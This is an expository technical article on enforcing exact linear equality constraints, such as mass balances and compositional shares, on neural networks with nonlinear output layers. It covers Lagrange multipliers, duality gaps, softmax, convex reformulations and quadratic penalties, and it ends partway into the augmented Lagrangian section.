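# Imposing hard linear equality constraints on neural networks with nonlinear output layers

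## Linear constraints, output layers and Lagrange multipliers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs come close to known examples. An approximate match is enough for most purposes, but some outputs must satisfy a linear equation exactly. For example, the parts of a whole must add up to the whole, and the mass entering a reactor in steady operation must equal the mass leaving it. Imposing a hard linear equality constraint means designing the network so that its outputs satisfy such an equation for every input.

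Suppose a network predicts the shares of sand, silt and clay in a soil sample, and its last step maps each of three numbers separately into the interval between 0 and 1. For one sample, it returns 0.02, 0.90 and 0.30. Each number is a possible share, but they sum to 1.22 instead of 1. *Soil Texture Prediction with Bayesian Generalized Additive Models for Spatial Compositional Data* (2025), which maps soils across the Basque Country, models the components jointly because separate models can give similarly inconsistent compositions.

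The extra 0.22 does not matter to someone who only wants to know that the sample is mostly silt. But multiplying the shares by a 100-tonne load gives 122 tonnes of soil, so any calculation that uses this result includes 22 tonnes that do not exist.

Chemical engineers often meet this second situation. They replace slow plant simulations with fast approximations, called surrogate models, and may train one network per unit and connect them. Chen, Constante Flores and Li argue in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) that a mass imbalance which hardly matters in an isolated unit becomes unacceptable in such a chain, because errors in the intermediate streams propagate and can grow. Their ordinary network for a simple reactor missed its balances by about 0.1, on data scaled so that each variable's largest value was 1. If each of ten linked units created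 even 1% of extra material, the stream leaving the tenth would be about 10% too large.

A weather model runs in a chain, taking its own forecast as the input for the next step. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured how the total water in the atmosphere drifted in ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020, relative to a reference reconstruction of the real weather. Of two purely data-driven models, Pangu-Weather lost about 0.27% of its water per day and GraphCast gained about 0.18%. NeuralGCM, which couples neural networks to a conventional physics solver, drifted by about 0.02%. Drift is not limited to neural networks, since the conventional forecasting system in the same comparison lost 0.10% of its water per day, and the reference itself does not conserve mass and energy perfectly.

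Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* that a forecast can break a conservation law and still be accurate. But they worry that consistent violations can make a model's climate drift and perhaps become unstable. They trained the weather model FuXi with and without corrections that restore the global balances at each step, and the corrected version forecast better, especially at longer lead times. The corrections also reset negative values of quantities such as rainfall to zero, so restoring the balances may not explain all of the improvement.

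Satisfying the balances exactly doesn't make a model accurate either, because a constraint removes only the errors that violate it and training has to reduce the rest. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) built a model of a vinyl acetate plant that kept the known mass balances and used networks only for the unknown reaction rates. The model fitted the plant's measurements closely, but the operating point it recommended lost close to 30% of the attainable profit in the worst case, compared with more than 50% for a model with no built-in physics.

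### The last layer

Most of a network's computation can stay out of sight here. Call the input x, and let the vector h hold the values that the last hidden layer computes from it. The output layer then does two things. It forms the pre-activations

u = Wh + c,

where W is a matrix of weights and c a vector of offsets, and it applies an output nonlinearity σ to each pre-activation:

z = σ(u), that is, z₁ = σ(u₁), z₂ = σ(u₂) and so on.

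*Expressing linear equality constraints in feedforward neural networks* (Rangarajan, He and colleagues, 2022) takes as its standard case a linear map followed by a nonlinearity σ applied to each component separately. The pre-activations can be any real numbers, but the outputs are limited to the range of σ, the set of values it can produce.

| Output nonlinearity | Formula | Range | A natural use |
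|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) | strictly between 0 and 1 | shares, probabilities |
| Exponential | eᵘ | above 0 | positive quantities such as concentrations |
| Hyperbolic tangent (tanh) | (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ) / (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ) | strictly between −1 and 1 | bounded quantities with a sign |
| Rectified linear unit (ReLU) | u if u > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 and above | flows that may stop entirely |

In the soil example, the pre-activations are about −3.89, 2.20 and −0.85, and the sigmoid turns them into 0.02, 0.90 and 0.30. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) notes that the choice of σ is already a kind of constraint, since it restricts outputs to an interval. But the functions in the table restrict each output separately. The 0.90 for silt depends only on the second pre-activation, so the output layer never compares or adds the three shares. All three shares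 do depend on the same h, and training on samples whose shares sum to one will usually bring the predicted sum near one for similar samples, but it doesn't guarantee that sum for any new sample.

### Writing the rule as Az = b

A linear equality constraint is a condition Az = b on the output vector z, where the matrix A and the vector b are known for the given input. Each of the m rows of A corresponds to one constraint. The soil shares have only one, with A = (1, 1, 1) and b = 1. The residual Az − b is the amount by which an output violates the constraint, which is 0.22 in this example.

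Chen and colleagues model a reactor whose constraint matrix A has two rows. Benzene and ethylene combine one for one into ethylbenzene, and the network predicts three outgoing molar flows: ethylbenzene z₁, unreacted benzene z₂ and unreacted ethylene z₃. Suppose 10 units of benzene and 8 of ethylene enter. All the benzene must leave either unreacted or as part of the product, so z₁ + z₂ = 10. The reaction uses equal amounts of the two feeds, so the surplus of benzene stays the same and z₂ − z₃ = 2. In matrix form, A has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and b = (10, 2). The outputs (6, 4, 2) and (7, 3, 1) both satisfy these constraints, so the network must still learn how far the reaction goes. A separate balance for ethylene, z₁ + z₃ = 8, would add no information because it is the first constraint minus the second.

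A requirement that parts add up to a total takes the same form. In the same authors' distillation example, the flows of three chemicals leaving the top of a column must add up to a total rate that the operator sets. This total is an input, so it goes into b. If the network also had to predict the total, as a fourth output, the constraint would be z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₄ = 0, with b = 0.

A hard constraint requires Az = b to hold for every input, up to a stated numerical tolerance. The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers. For example, Chen and colleagues' hard-constrained network satisfied its balances to about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic. A soft constraint discourages violations by adding a penalty to the training loss, typically a positive constant times the squared length of Az − b. *T-SKM-Net* (2025) gives the usual view that penalties are simple to add and keep the network differentiable,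 but cannot strictly guarantee that the constraint holds. After training, the penalty is not used to compute predictions.

A third option is to leave the network unchanged and impose the constraint in the calculation that uses its output. *Superstructure Optimization with Embedded Neural Networks for Sustainable Aviation Fuel Production* (2025) does this for networks that predict the composition of process streams. The surrounding optimisation problem includes an equation that makes the mass fractions in each active stream sum to one. This approach suits planners who are already solving an optimisation problem, but it doesn't make the network's own predictions satisfy the constraint.

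### A multiplier at work

The classical way to handle an equality constraint is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier for it. Suppose two pumps must together move 3 units of water, where moving z₁ units through the first costs z₁² and moving z₂ units through the second costs 2z₂². The problem is to minimise z₁² + 2z₂² subject to z₁ + z₂ = 3. This is a small variant of the least-norm problem, which Boyd and Vandenberghe solve in the same way in *Convex Optimization*.

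The first step is to add the residual to the cost, multiplied by a new variable λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(z, λ) = z₁² + 2z₂² + λ(z₁ + z₂ − 3).

This function is the Lagrangian. For a fixed λ, z is unconstrained, so we can find the minimum by setting the derivatives to zero. This gives 2z₁ + λ = 0 and 4z₂ + λ = 0, hence z₁ = −λ/2 and z₂ = −λ/4. The two outputs are linked only through λ. With λ = −2 the pumps move 1 and 0.5, which is 1.5 too little in total. With λ = −4 they move 2 and 1, the constraint holds, and the cost is 4 + 2 = 6.

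The multiplier also gives the marginal cost of water, which is −λ. At the solution, this is 4 per unit through either pump, so raising the requirement from 3 to 3.1 should add about 0.4 to the cost. The exact new cost is 6.407.

For a general cost f(z) and constraint Az = b, the Lagrangian is

L(z, λ) = f(z) + λᵀ(Az − b),

with one multiplier for each row of A. Minimising it over z leaves a function of the multipliers alone, the dual function g(λ). In the pump problem, substituting z₁ = −λ/2 and z₂ = −λ/4 into L gives g(λ) = −(3/8)λ² − 3λ. At λ = −2 this is 4.5 and at λ = −4 it is 6. Its slope at any λ equals the residual of the corresponding z, so climbing to the top of g and closing the residual are the same task.

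No value of g can exceed the true minimum cost. For any z that satisfies the constraint, the added term is zero, so f(z) = L(z, λ), and L(z, λ) is at least g(λ) because g(λ) is the minimum over all z. The dual problem is to choose λ to make this lower bound as high as possible. Weak duality, which holds for every problem, means that the best bound never exceeds the true optimum. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, as it is for the pumps, strong duality holds, and solving for the multipliers gives the true optimal value.

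The standard conditions for strong duality include a convex cost, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and affine equality constraints, meaning constraints that are linear up to a constant, such as Az = b. The midpoint of two points that satisfy affine equalities also satisfies them, which is generally not true of curved equalities. The other usual requirement is Slater's condition. When all the constraints are equalities, it reduces to requiring that some permitted point lie inside the region where the cost is defined. For example, if the cost is defined only for shares between 0 and 1, three shares can meet this requirement when they must sum to 1, but not when they must sum to 3.5.

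Boyd and Vandenberghe's two-way partitioning problem shows that a duality gap can appear when an equality constraint is nonlinear. Its smallest interesting version assigns three items to two groups, coded +1 and −1. The objective adds 2 for every pair that shares a group and subtracts 2 for every pair that does not. The constraints are x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₃² = 1. Two of the three items must share a group, so the minimum is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. The best lower bound that any multipliers can give is −3, which leaves a gap of 1. Under the constraints, the objective equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − 3. The dual bound is the value this expression would have if the sum were zero, but three values of ±1 cannot sum to zero.

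### Softmax

One familiar output layer does combine a nonlinearity with an exact linear rule. Softmax exponentiates every pre-activation and divides by the total:

zₖ = exp(uₖ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … ).

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one for any weights, including the random ones before training. Classifiers use softmax to turn scores into probabilities, but it also works for physical fractions. *Optimizing material composition determination in dual-energy computed tomography* describes a model that uses two X-ray attenuation measurements to predict the fractions of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen in soft tissue, and of the same elements plus calcium in bone. The model is a single linear layer followed by softmax, with 12 weights and offsets for soft tissue and 15 for bone.

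Unlike the functions in the table, softmax makes every output depend on every pre-activation. For the soil network's pre-activations of −3.89, 2.20 and −0.85, it returns roughly 0.002, 0.952 and 0.045. These outputs sum to 1, but clay has fallen from 0.30 to under 0.05, so the network has to be trained with softmax rather than have it replace the sigmoids after training.

Dividing by the total in this formula is the same as subtracting one shared number, the logarithm of that total, from every pre-activation and then applying the exponential to each. The shared number is a Lagrange multiplier with its sign reversed. As with the pumps, adjusting this one number moves all the outputs until they meet the constraint.

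However, softmax enforces only one constraint, a single row of ones with b = 1, or with another known total if the outputs are rescaled. The reactor example has two rows, one of them with a minus sign, and other problems need sigmoid or tanh outputs instead of exponentials. Rangarajan and colleagues start from softmax and conclude that the approach generalises to other linear equality constraints, but requires solving for extra variables for each input.

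## Why a linear constraint on the outputs becomes a nonlinear constraint on the weights

Softmax satisfies its constraint by changing the output function. An alternative is to keep the output layer as it is and look for weights that make Az = b hold. This works well when the layer has no nonlinearity.

### A linear output layer

Without σ, the output is z = Wh + c and the constraint becomes

AWh + Ac = b.

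Suppose b is the same for every input. If AW = 0 and Ac = b, then A(Wh + c) = b for any h, so the constraint holds for every input, whether or not it resembles the training data. Both conditions are linear in W and c. They are also necessary if the differences between hidden vectors span the hidden space. Any two inputs that satisfy the constraint, with hidden vectors h and h′, give AW(h − h′) = 0, so AW must be 0 when these differences span the space, and then Ac must equal b.

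In the reactor example, where A has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), the condition AW = 0 means that every column of W is a multiple of (1, −1, −1), which matches the one-for-one reaction. With 10 units of benzene and 8 of ethylene entering, a suitable c is (0, 10, 8), the flows when nothing reacts. The output is then

z = (t, 10 − t, 8 − t),

where t is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus an offset. Setting t = 6 gives the flows (6, 4, 2), and the network has only t left to learn. If the feed changes from one input to the next, b changes too and a constant c no longer works, but c can simply list the current feeds. For a general A with no redundant rows, the formulas of Rangarajan and colleagues for the linear case supply a suitable offset, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b.

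The constraint doesn't make training harder either. For fixed h, the squared error is a convex function of W and c, and the constraints on them are affine, so strong duality holds. Plain gradient descent also preserves the constraint if both the target and the output satisfy it. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to W is (z − y)hᵀ, and A(z − y) = 0, so a gradient step leaves AW unchanged. Rangarajan and colleagues prove a version of this for their Lagrangian. The argument requires targets that satisfy the constraint exactly, which noisy measurements usually don't. It also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, would generally break the constraint.

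The linear layer can output negative flows. For example, t = 9 gives the flows (9, 1, −1), which satisfy both balances but have a negative amount of ethylene leaving the reactor. An output nonlinearity such as the exponential would rule this out.

### Adding the nonlinearity

With σ in place, the constraint is

Aσ(Wh + c) = b.

The matrix A now multiplies σ(Wh + c), not Wh + c itself, so AW = 0 no longer makes the constraint hold. To see the shape of the weights that do satisfy it, take a single input, so that h is fixed, and two exponential outputs that must sum to 1:

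exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) = 1.

The outputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) both satisfy this. Halfway between their pre-activations, the sum is too small:

| Point | Pre-activations | Outputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.693, −0.693 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | −0.105, −2.303 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 |
| Midpoint of the pre-activations | −0.399, −1.498 | 0.671, 0.224 | 0.894 |

Averaging the outputs would have given (0.7, 0.3), which satisfies the constraint. But with an exponential output layer, averaging the pre-activations gives the geometric mean of the outputs, here √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.671, which is below the ordinary average unless the two outputs are equal. For a given h, the pre-activations are linear in the weights, so averaging two permitted sets of weights also averages their pre-activations and can violate the constraint, because the permitted weights lie on a curved surface.

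This matters because convex optimisation requires equality constraints to be affine. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that a local minimum of a convex problem is a global one by supposing that a better permitted point exists and taking a short step towards it in a straight line. The step lands on another permitted point with a lower objective value, so the starting point was not a local minimum. On a curved surface, the step can land on a point that violates the constraint, and the proof fails.

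Some constraints stay linear. If two sigmoid outputs must sum to 1, the second must equal 1 − σ(u₁) = σ(−u₁), so the constraint becomes u₂ = −u₁. Giving the second output the negated weights and offset of the first satisfies it for every input. Fixed ratios between exponential outputs also stay linear. If a mix needs three parts of sand to one of cement, exp(u₁) = 3 exp(u₂) becomes u₁ − u₂ = ln 3. The same distinction appears in geometric programming, a class of problems that become convex after taking logarithms. Tibshirani's lecture slides, *Convexity II*, define these problems so that an equality may fix a single product of powers but not a sum of several such products.

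The sigmoid exception does not extend beyond two outputs. The shares (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both sum to 1, but applying the sigmoid to the average of their pre-activations gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which sums to 0.9.

### When a duality gap appears

When the set of permitted weights is curved, strong duality is no longer guaranteed, but the duality gap can still be zero. Two small problems illustrate this.

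In the first, a single weight w determines two outputs, exp(w) and exp(−w), which must sum to 2.5. The objective is w², standing in for a training loss. Only two weights satisfy the constraint, w = ln 2 and w = −ln 2, which give the outputs 2 and 0.5 in one order or the other. The minimum is therefore (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48. The Lagrangian is

L(w, λ) = w² + λ(exp(w) + exp(−w) − 2.5).

If λ is zero or positive, L is smallest at w = 0, where the outputs sum to 2, so the dual function is g(λ) = −0.5λ. If λ is negative, the exponentials eventually outgrow w² and L falls without limit, so g(λ) = −∞. The best dual value is therefore 0, at λ = 0, and the duality gap is 0.48.

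The multiplier λ ≈ −0.92 does make the derivative of L zero at the true solution, w = ln 2. But the second derivative there is about −0.31, so the solution is a local maximum of L, and an algorithm that minimises L over w for this λ would move away from it. This cannot happen in a convex problem. As Rosenberg explains in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe’s Convex Optimization*, the proof that such a stationary point is optimal relies on L being convex in the variables.

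The second problem is to minimise w₁² + w₂² subject to exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) = 1. The solution is w₁ = w₂ = −ln 2, where the objective value is about 0.961. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian L to zero at this point gives λ = 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77. Because λ is positive, L is a sum of convex functions, so the stationary point is its global minimum. The dual value is therefore also about 0.961 and the duality gap is zero, even though the permitted set is the same curve as in the table above.

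In both problems, the objective alone would set the weights to zero, which makes the outputs sum to 2. The second constraint requires a smaller sum, which takes a positive multiplier. This adds a multiple of the sum of exponentials, a convex function, so L stays convex. The first constraint requires a larger sum, which takes a negative multiplier, and subtracting a convex function can make L nonconvex.

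An exercise from Boyd and Vandenberghe's book, set in CMU's *Homework 1* for a convex optimisation course, turns this into a method by replacing a convex equality h(x) = 0 with the inequality h(x) ≤ 0, which makes the problem convex. If the solution always lies on the boundary, where h(x) = 0, it also solves the original problem. This is guaranteed if increasing some variable raises the objective and lowers h without making any other constraint easier to satisfy. The second problem meets this condition after a change of sign, because making w₁ more negative raises the objective and lowers the sum. In the first problem, the inequality allows w = 0, and the relaxed optimum is 0, the same as the dual bound.

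During training, a network's outputs will usually sum to too much for some inputs and too little for others, so they won't all be on the favourable side. Many problems have no favourable side at all. The reactor's second balance, z₂ − z₃ = 2, becomes a difference of two exponentials, which is neither convex nor concave. The sigmoid is convex for negative pre-activations and concave for positive ones, so neither sign of the multiplier guarantees a convex Lagrangian. Some theorems show that, under suitable assumptions, the gap closes for constraints that need to hold only on average over the inputs, but a mass balance must hold for each input.

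### One set of weights for many inputs

So far h has been fixed. In a real network, every input has its own h and adds m more conditions on the same weights. If the reactor network has 32 values in its last hidden layer, its output layer has 99 weights and offsets, and 50 training inputs already impose 100 conditions on them.

In the linear case with a constant feed, this count is misleading because the conditions for any number of inputs all follow from the 66 equations in AW = 0 and Ac = b. These equations leave 33 free numbers, which are the weights and offset that determine t.

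With a nonlinearity, the conditions don't simplify in this way. For example, a network might have one hidden value h and two outputs, exp(w₁h + c₁) and exp(w₂h + c₂), that must sum to 1. Unless both weights are zero, the sum is a strictly convex function of h, so it can equal 1 for at most two values of h. If the constraint must hold for three different values of h, both weights must be zero, and the outputs no longer depend on the input.

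Something similar happens with sigmoids and tanh, however many hidden values there are. The relevant results come from research on when two networks compute the same function. That research considers weighted sums of hidden units, but a row of A forms a weighted sum of output units in the same way. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, restate a lemma that Sussmann proved in 1992. Non-constant tanh units can add up to a constant in only two basic ways:

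- two identical units have opposite coefficients, or
- two units with equal coefficients are mirror images, since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u).

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the same two cases among the ways a unit can be redundant, along with two trivial ones, a unit with a zero coefficient and a unit that is constant because its incoming weights are zero. The lemma concerns sums that are constant for all inputs, but because tanh is analytic, a sum that is constant on any small open region is constant everywhere, so the lemma also applies to such sums.

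The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so the lemma covers it too, except that a mirrored pair of sigmoids sums to 1 instead of 0. The three soil shares all have the coefficient 1, so identical units can't cancel. A mirrored pair would leave 0 for the third share, and a sigmoid never reaches 0. If h ranges over an open set, meaning a region with some extent in every direction, all three shares must therefore be constant, and the network would predict the same soil everywhere.

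The usual hidden layers can't make varying shares sum to exactly 1 either. The lemma doesn't apply to h directly, because h need not fill an open set. If a network has four inputs and 32 hidden values, for example, h lies on a surface of at most four dimensions in a 32-dimensional space. In principle, the hidden layers could bend this surface so that the outputs always sum to 1. But ReLU hidden layers divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the pre-activations are a linear function of the input x plus a constant. The lemma then applies to x in place of h, so the three shares are constant within each region. Since the network is continuous, they are constant everywhere.

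For tanh hidden layers, Vlačić and Bölcskei prove a counterpart of the lemma that holds at any depth. If a tanh network outputs zero for every input, removing its redundant units step by step leaves no units. So once duplicate hidden units are merged, the non-constant outputs in a constraint must still cancel as identical or mirrored units.

A large enough network can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, including one whose three shares sum to 1, so its residual can be very small. But with these hidden layers and sigmoid outputs, no choice of weights makes the residual exactly zero over a whole region while the shares vary.

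ReLU outputs behave differently. Where every output unit is active, the layer is linear and AW = 0 is enough. The trouble starts when a unit switches off. In the reactor with t = 9, a ReLU turns the flows (9, 1, −1) into (9, 1, 0), and the surplus of benzene drops from 2 to 1. Cancellation among three different units is also possible with such functions. Vlačić and Bölcskei give an example for the clipped ReLU, ρ, which limits its argument to between 0 and 1:

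ρ(u) = ½ρ(2u) + ½ρ(2u − 1).

Three outputs of this kind can vary with the input and always satisfy z₁ − ½z₂ − ½z₃ = 0.

A less ambitious aim is to impose the constraint only at a finite set of inputs. The linear independence argument doesn't rule this out, but it is hard in practice. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) trained a network to estimate the positions of 17 body joints from a photograph, with six symmetry constraints such as equal lengths for the left and right forearms. Their network had a linear output layer and nonlinear constraints, the reverse of the situation here, but the constraints again became nonlinear conditions on shared weights. They used 80% of their 162,008 images for training, so imposing all six constraints on each training image would take almost 780,000 conditions, each with its own multiplier.

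They handled the conditions in small batches. At each step, they replaced the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and solved for a change in the weights that would satisfy those approximations. The hard-constraint versions did about as well as soft penalties, but they were 10 to 100 times slower on average and didn't satisfy the constraints exactly even on the training images.

Márquez-Neila and colleagues put much of the blame on linear approximations that are nearly dependent. A small example shows why this is a problem. Suppose two inputs have hidden values of 1 and 1.01, and the conditions require a pre-activation to rise by 0.1 for the first and fall by 0.1 for the second. The changes in weight and offset, Δw and Δc, must satisfy

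Δw + Δc = 0.1 and 1.01Δw + Δc = −0.1,

which gives Δw = −20. A linear approximation around the current weights is unlikely to be any good that far away.

Their other explanation is that each new batch can undo what the last one achieved. To test these ideas without a network, they looked for a point common to 200 nearly identical spheres in a million dimensions, using 20 spheres at a time. Penalties again worked better and more smoothly. In a two-dimensional version, keeping the same two constraints throughout gave a steady path, while switching between pairs made it erratic. This suggests that the changing batches hurt at least as much as the near-dependence. A method that could enforce all the constraints at every step might do better, but each step would take much more computation.

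### Two sources of nonconvexity

Rangarajan and colleagues trace the difficulty to the output nonlinearity. Applying the standard Lagrangian method to linear constraints on the outputs produces nonlinear constraints on the top-layer weights, which don't fit the usual theory of convex optimisation. They are correct, but this difficulty is easy to confuse with the nonconvexity of training a multilayer network, which is present even without constraints.

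The training loss is nonconvex in the weights even without a constraint on the outputs, partly because the network multiplies the weights of successive layers. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. For an input of 1, it contributes 6 to the output. Swapping the two weights also gives 6, but setting both to their average, 2.5, gives 6.25. If the correct answer is 6, the point halfway between two settings with zero error has a positive error. The hidden nonlinearities add further complications.

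With the hidden values fixed, fitting the last layer's weights is a convex problem for some losses, and the constraint can destroy that convexity. A matched loss uses the integral of the output nonlinearity. For an exponential output with input u and target y, it is exp(u) − yu, which is convex in u and therefore in the last layer's weights, so the unconstrained problem is convex, as in logistic regression. Requiring two or more such outputs to sum to a fixed total restricts the weights to a curved surface. If a network instead combines sigmoid outputs with squared error, the last layer's problem is generally nonconvex even without the constraint.

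Rangarajan and colleagues respond by imposing the constraint on auxiliary copies of the outputs, one set for each training example, which makes it linear again. They present the obstacle as one of optimisation. For three sigmoid shares, however, even a perfect optimiser would fail, because no fixed weights in an ordinary ReLU or tanh network satisfy the constraint exactly and still let the shares vary with the input. Something beyond the usual weights has to adjust to each input, as the logarithm of the total does in softmax.

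### Convex reformulations of shallow networks

The ordinary nonconvexity of training can sometimes be avoided. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, showed that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output is equivalent to a convex problem when the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

Each hidden ReLU is active for some training examples and inactive for the others. Pilanci and Ergen list every activation pattern a unit could have on the training data. Once the pattern is fixed, the ReLU is linear on that data, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. They replace each product with a single new vector, using separate vectors for positive and negative outgoing weights, and add linear inequalities to ensure that each vector produces its assigned pattern.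 In the example above, the weights 2 and 3 would become the single number 6, and the problem with averaging would disappear.

The convex problem has the same optimal value as the original one if the network has enough hidden units, and n + 1 are always enough for n training examples. The optimal weights can be recovered from the convex problem's solution. The drawback is the number of patterns, which the upper bound allows to reach about a million with 1,000 examples and three input features, and more than 10²¹ with ten features. The computation required grows only polynomially with the number of examples when the number of features is fixed, but exponentially with the number of features.

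Pilanci and Ergen reduce this computation by sampling a subset of the patterns. The result is then an approximation, but in their experiments sampling often worked better than ordinary training. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of possible patterns. In a practical application, *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses convex two-layer networks as the basis for a method of fine-tuning models on preferences.

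For linear outputs, the reformulation suits equality constraints because the new variables enter the output linearly, so a condition Az = b at a training example is affine in them. But a constraint that links several outputs needs a network with several outputs, which makes the convex problem harder. In *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020) show that it becomes a copositive program, a type of convex problem whose permitted set is difficult to describe. Their exact algorithms still take time exponential in the dimension. The activation patterns also refer only to the training examples, so conditions imposed there need not hold at new inputs. With a linear output layer, the conditions AW = 0 and Ac = b are simpler, and they are stronger because they make the constraint hold at every input.

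When the output layer is nonlinear, the constraint remains nonlinear after the reformulation. Pilanci and Ergen's result extends to any convex loss, so an unconstrained network with an exponential or sigmoid output and a matched loss can still have a convex training problem. But the constraint applies σ to a linear expression in the new variables, as it did to Wh + c before. Two exponential outputs that must sum to 1 still sum to 0.894 at the midpoint.

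Later research has extended the convex approach to other architectures. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) lists versions for convolutional networks, transformers and deeper networks, and notes that exact training algorithms for two-layer networks are often intractable in practice. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) covers deep linear networks, but even for these it leaves constrained training to future work.

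## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers during training

The least disruptive way to impose Az = b is to keep the architecture and change the training objective, as penalties and Lagrange multipliers both do. After training, the network still computes z = σ(Wh + c), so any benefit must come from the learned weights.

### The quadratic penalty

A quadratic penalty adds (ρ/2)‖Az − b‖² to the loss, where the constant ρ > 0 is the penalty weight. Its effect is easiest to calculate without a network, treating the outputs as numbers that training can set freely. Suppose a laboratory measured the three soil shares of one sample separately and got y = (0.02, 0.90, 0.30), which sum to 1.22. With a = (1, 1, 1) and b = 1, the penalised loss is

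½‖z − y‖² + (ρ/2)(a·z − b)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives z = y − ρra, where r = a·z − b is the residual that remains. Taking the product of both sides with a and subtracting b gives r = r₀ − ρ‖a‖²r, where r₀ = a·y − b is the residual of the measurements. Hence

r = r₀ / (1 + ρ‖a‖²).

No finite weight removes the residual completely. Here r₀ = 0.22 and ‖a‖² = 3, so a weight of 10 leaves a residual of 0.22/31, or about 0.0071, and a weight of 1000 leaves about 0.00007. For the 100-tonne load, the predictions would add up to about 710 kg or 7 kg more soil than the load contains.

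A larger weight also makes the problem harder to solve numerically. The second derivative of the loss is 1 in any direction that keeps the sum fixed, and 1 + 3ρ in the direction that changes all three shares equally. Their ratio, the condition number, rises from 31 at ρ = 10 to 3001 at ρ = 1000. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it moves slowly in the flat ones. With the best fixed step size, halving the error takes about 11 steps at ρ = 10 and more than 1,000 at ρ = 1000.

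With several constraints, the remaining residuals are (I + ρAAᵀ)⁻¹ times the original ones, and some combinations shrink faster than others. In the reactor example, the sum of the two residuals shrinks by a factor of 1 + 3ρ, but their difference, which is the error in the ethylene balance, shrinks by a factor of only 1 + ρ. If two rows of A were almost identical, the difference between their residuals would hardly shrink.

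The situation is better if the training targets already satisfy the constraint, as they do when they come from a simulator that conserves mass. Then r₀ = 0 and the formula gives a residual of zero for every ρ, because the loss and the penalty have the same minimum. A real network won't fit its targets perfectly, but the penalty still takes a simple form. If e = z − y is the prediction error, the residual is just a·e, and the penalised loss becomes

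½‖e‖² + (ρ/2)(a·e)².

This is a reweighted squared error. At ρ = 10, an error that changes the total is weighted 31 times as heavily as an equally large error that leaves the total unchanged. So on labelled examples the penalty adds no information beyond what the targets already contain, although it can shift the errors to where they do less harm. It can add information on unlabelled inputs, since computing a residual doesn't require a target.

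An output nonlinearity weakens the penalty's effect on some outputs. The derivative of the penalty with respect to a pre-activation is ρr times the slope of σ, which for a sigmoid is z(1 − z). For the shares 0.02, 0.90 and 0.30, the slopes are about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.21, so the penalty's gradient is more than ten times as large for clay's pre-activation as for sand's. The penalty barely moves an output very close to 0 or 1, even if that output is wrong.

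Increasing the penalty weight ρ does not turn the penalty into a useful hard constraint here either. With ReLU hidden layers and three sigmoid shares, only constant predictions satisfy the constraint exactly over a whole region. If training covered every input in that region and the network's weights were bounded, increasing ρ without limit would push a network of fixed size towards predicting the same soil throughout the region. In practice, ρ has to balance satisfying the constraint against fitting the data.

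### Updating a multiplier

The penalty leaves a residual because its gradient is proportional to that residual. The data loss pulls the shares toward the measurements, and the penalty can balance this pull only if the residual is nonzero. A Lagrange multiplier can balance it when the residual is zero.

For the single soil sample, the Lagrangian is ½‖z − y‖² + λ(a·z − b). Its minimum is at z = y − λa, where the residual is 0.22 − 3λ, so the right multiplier is 0.22/3 ≈ 0.073. Training can find this value by raising λ when the sum is too large and lowering it when the sum is too small:

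λ ← λ + η(a·z − b).

This is gradient ascent on the dual function, whose slope is the residual. With a step size η of 0.1, each update multiplies the residual by 0.7, and ten updates reduce it to 0.006. With η above 2/3, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

Minimising over a network's weights after every multiplier update would take a lot of computation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual shortcut, in which each iteration updates the multipliers from the current residuals and then takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights. Multipliers for equality constraints can have either sign, unlike those for inequality constraints, which must not go below zero.

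Alternating updates can oscillate. λ keeps rising as long as the sum is too large, so it peaks just as the sum becomes correct and then pushes the sum too low. These swings die out in a well-behaved convex problem if the steps are small enough, but they may not in a nonconvex one, where even the correct multiplier may not help. In the earlier problem of minimising w² subject to exp(w) + exp(−w) = 2.5, gradient descent moves away from the solution even with the correct multiplier of −0.92.

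### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian uses the multiplier and the quadratic penalty together. For a loss f and a single residual r, it is

f + λr + (ρ/2)r².

*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) gives a typical procedure for training with it:

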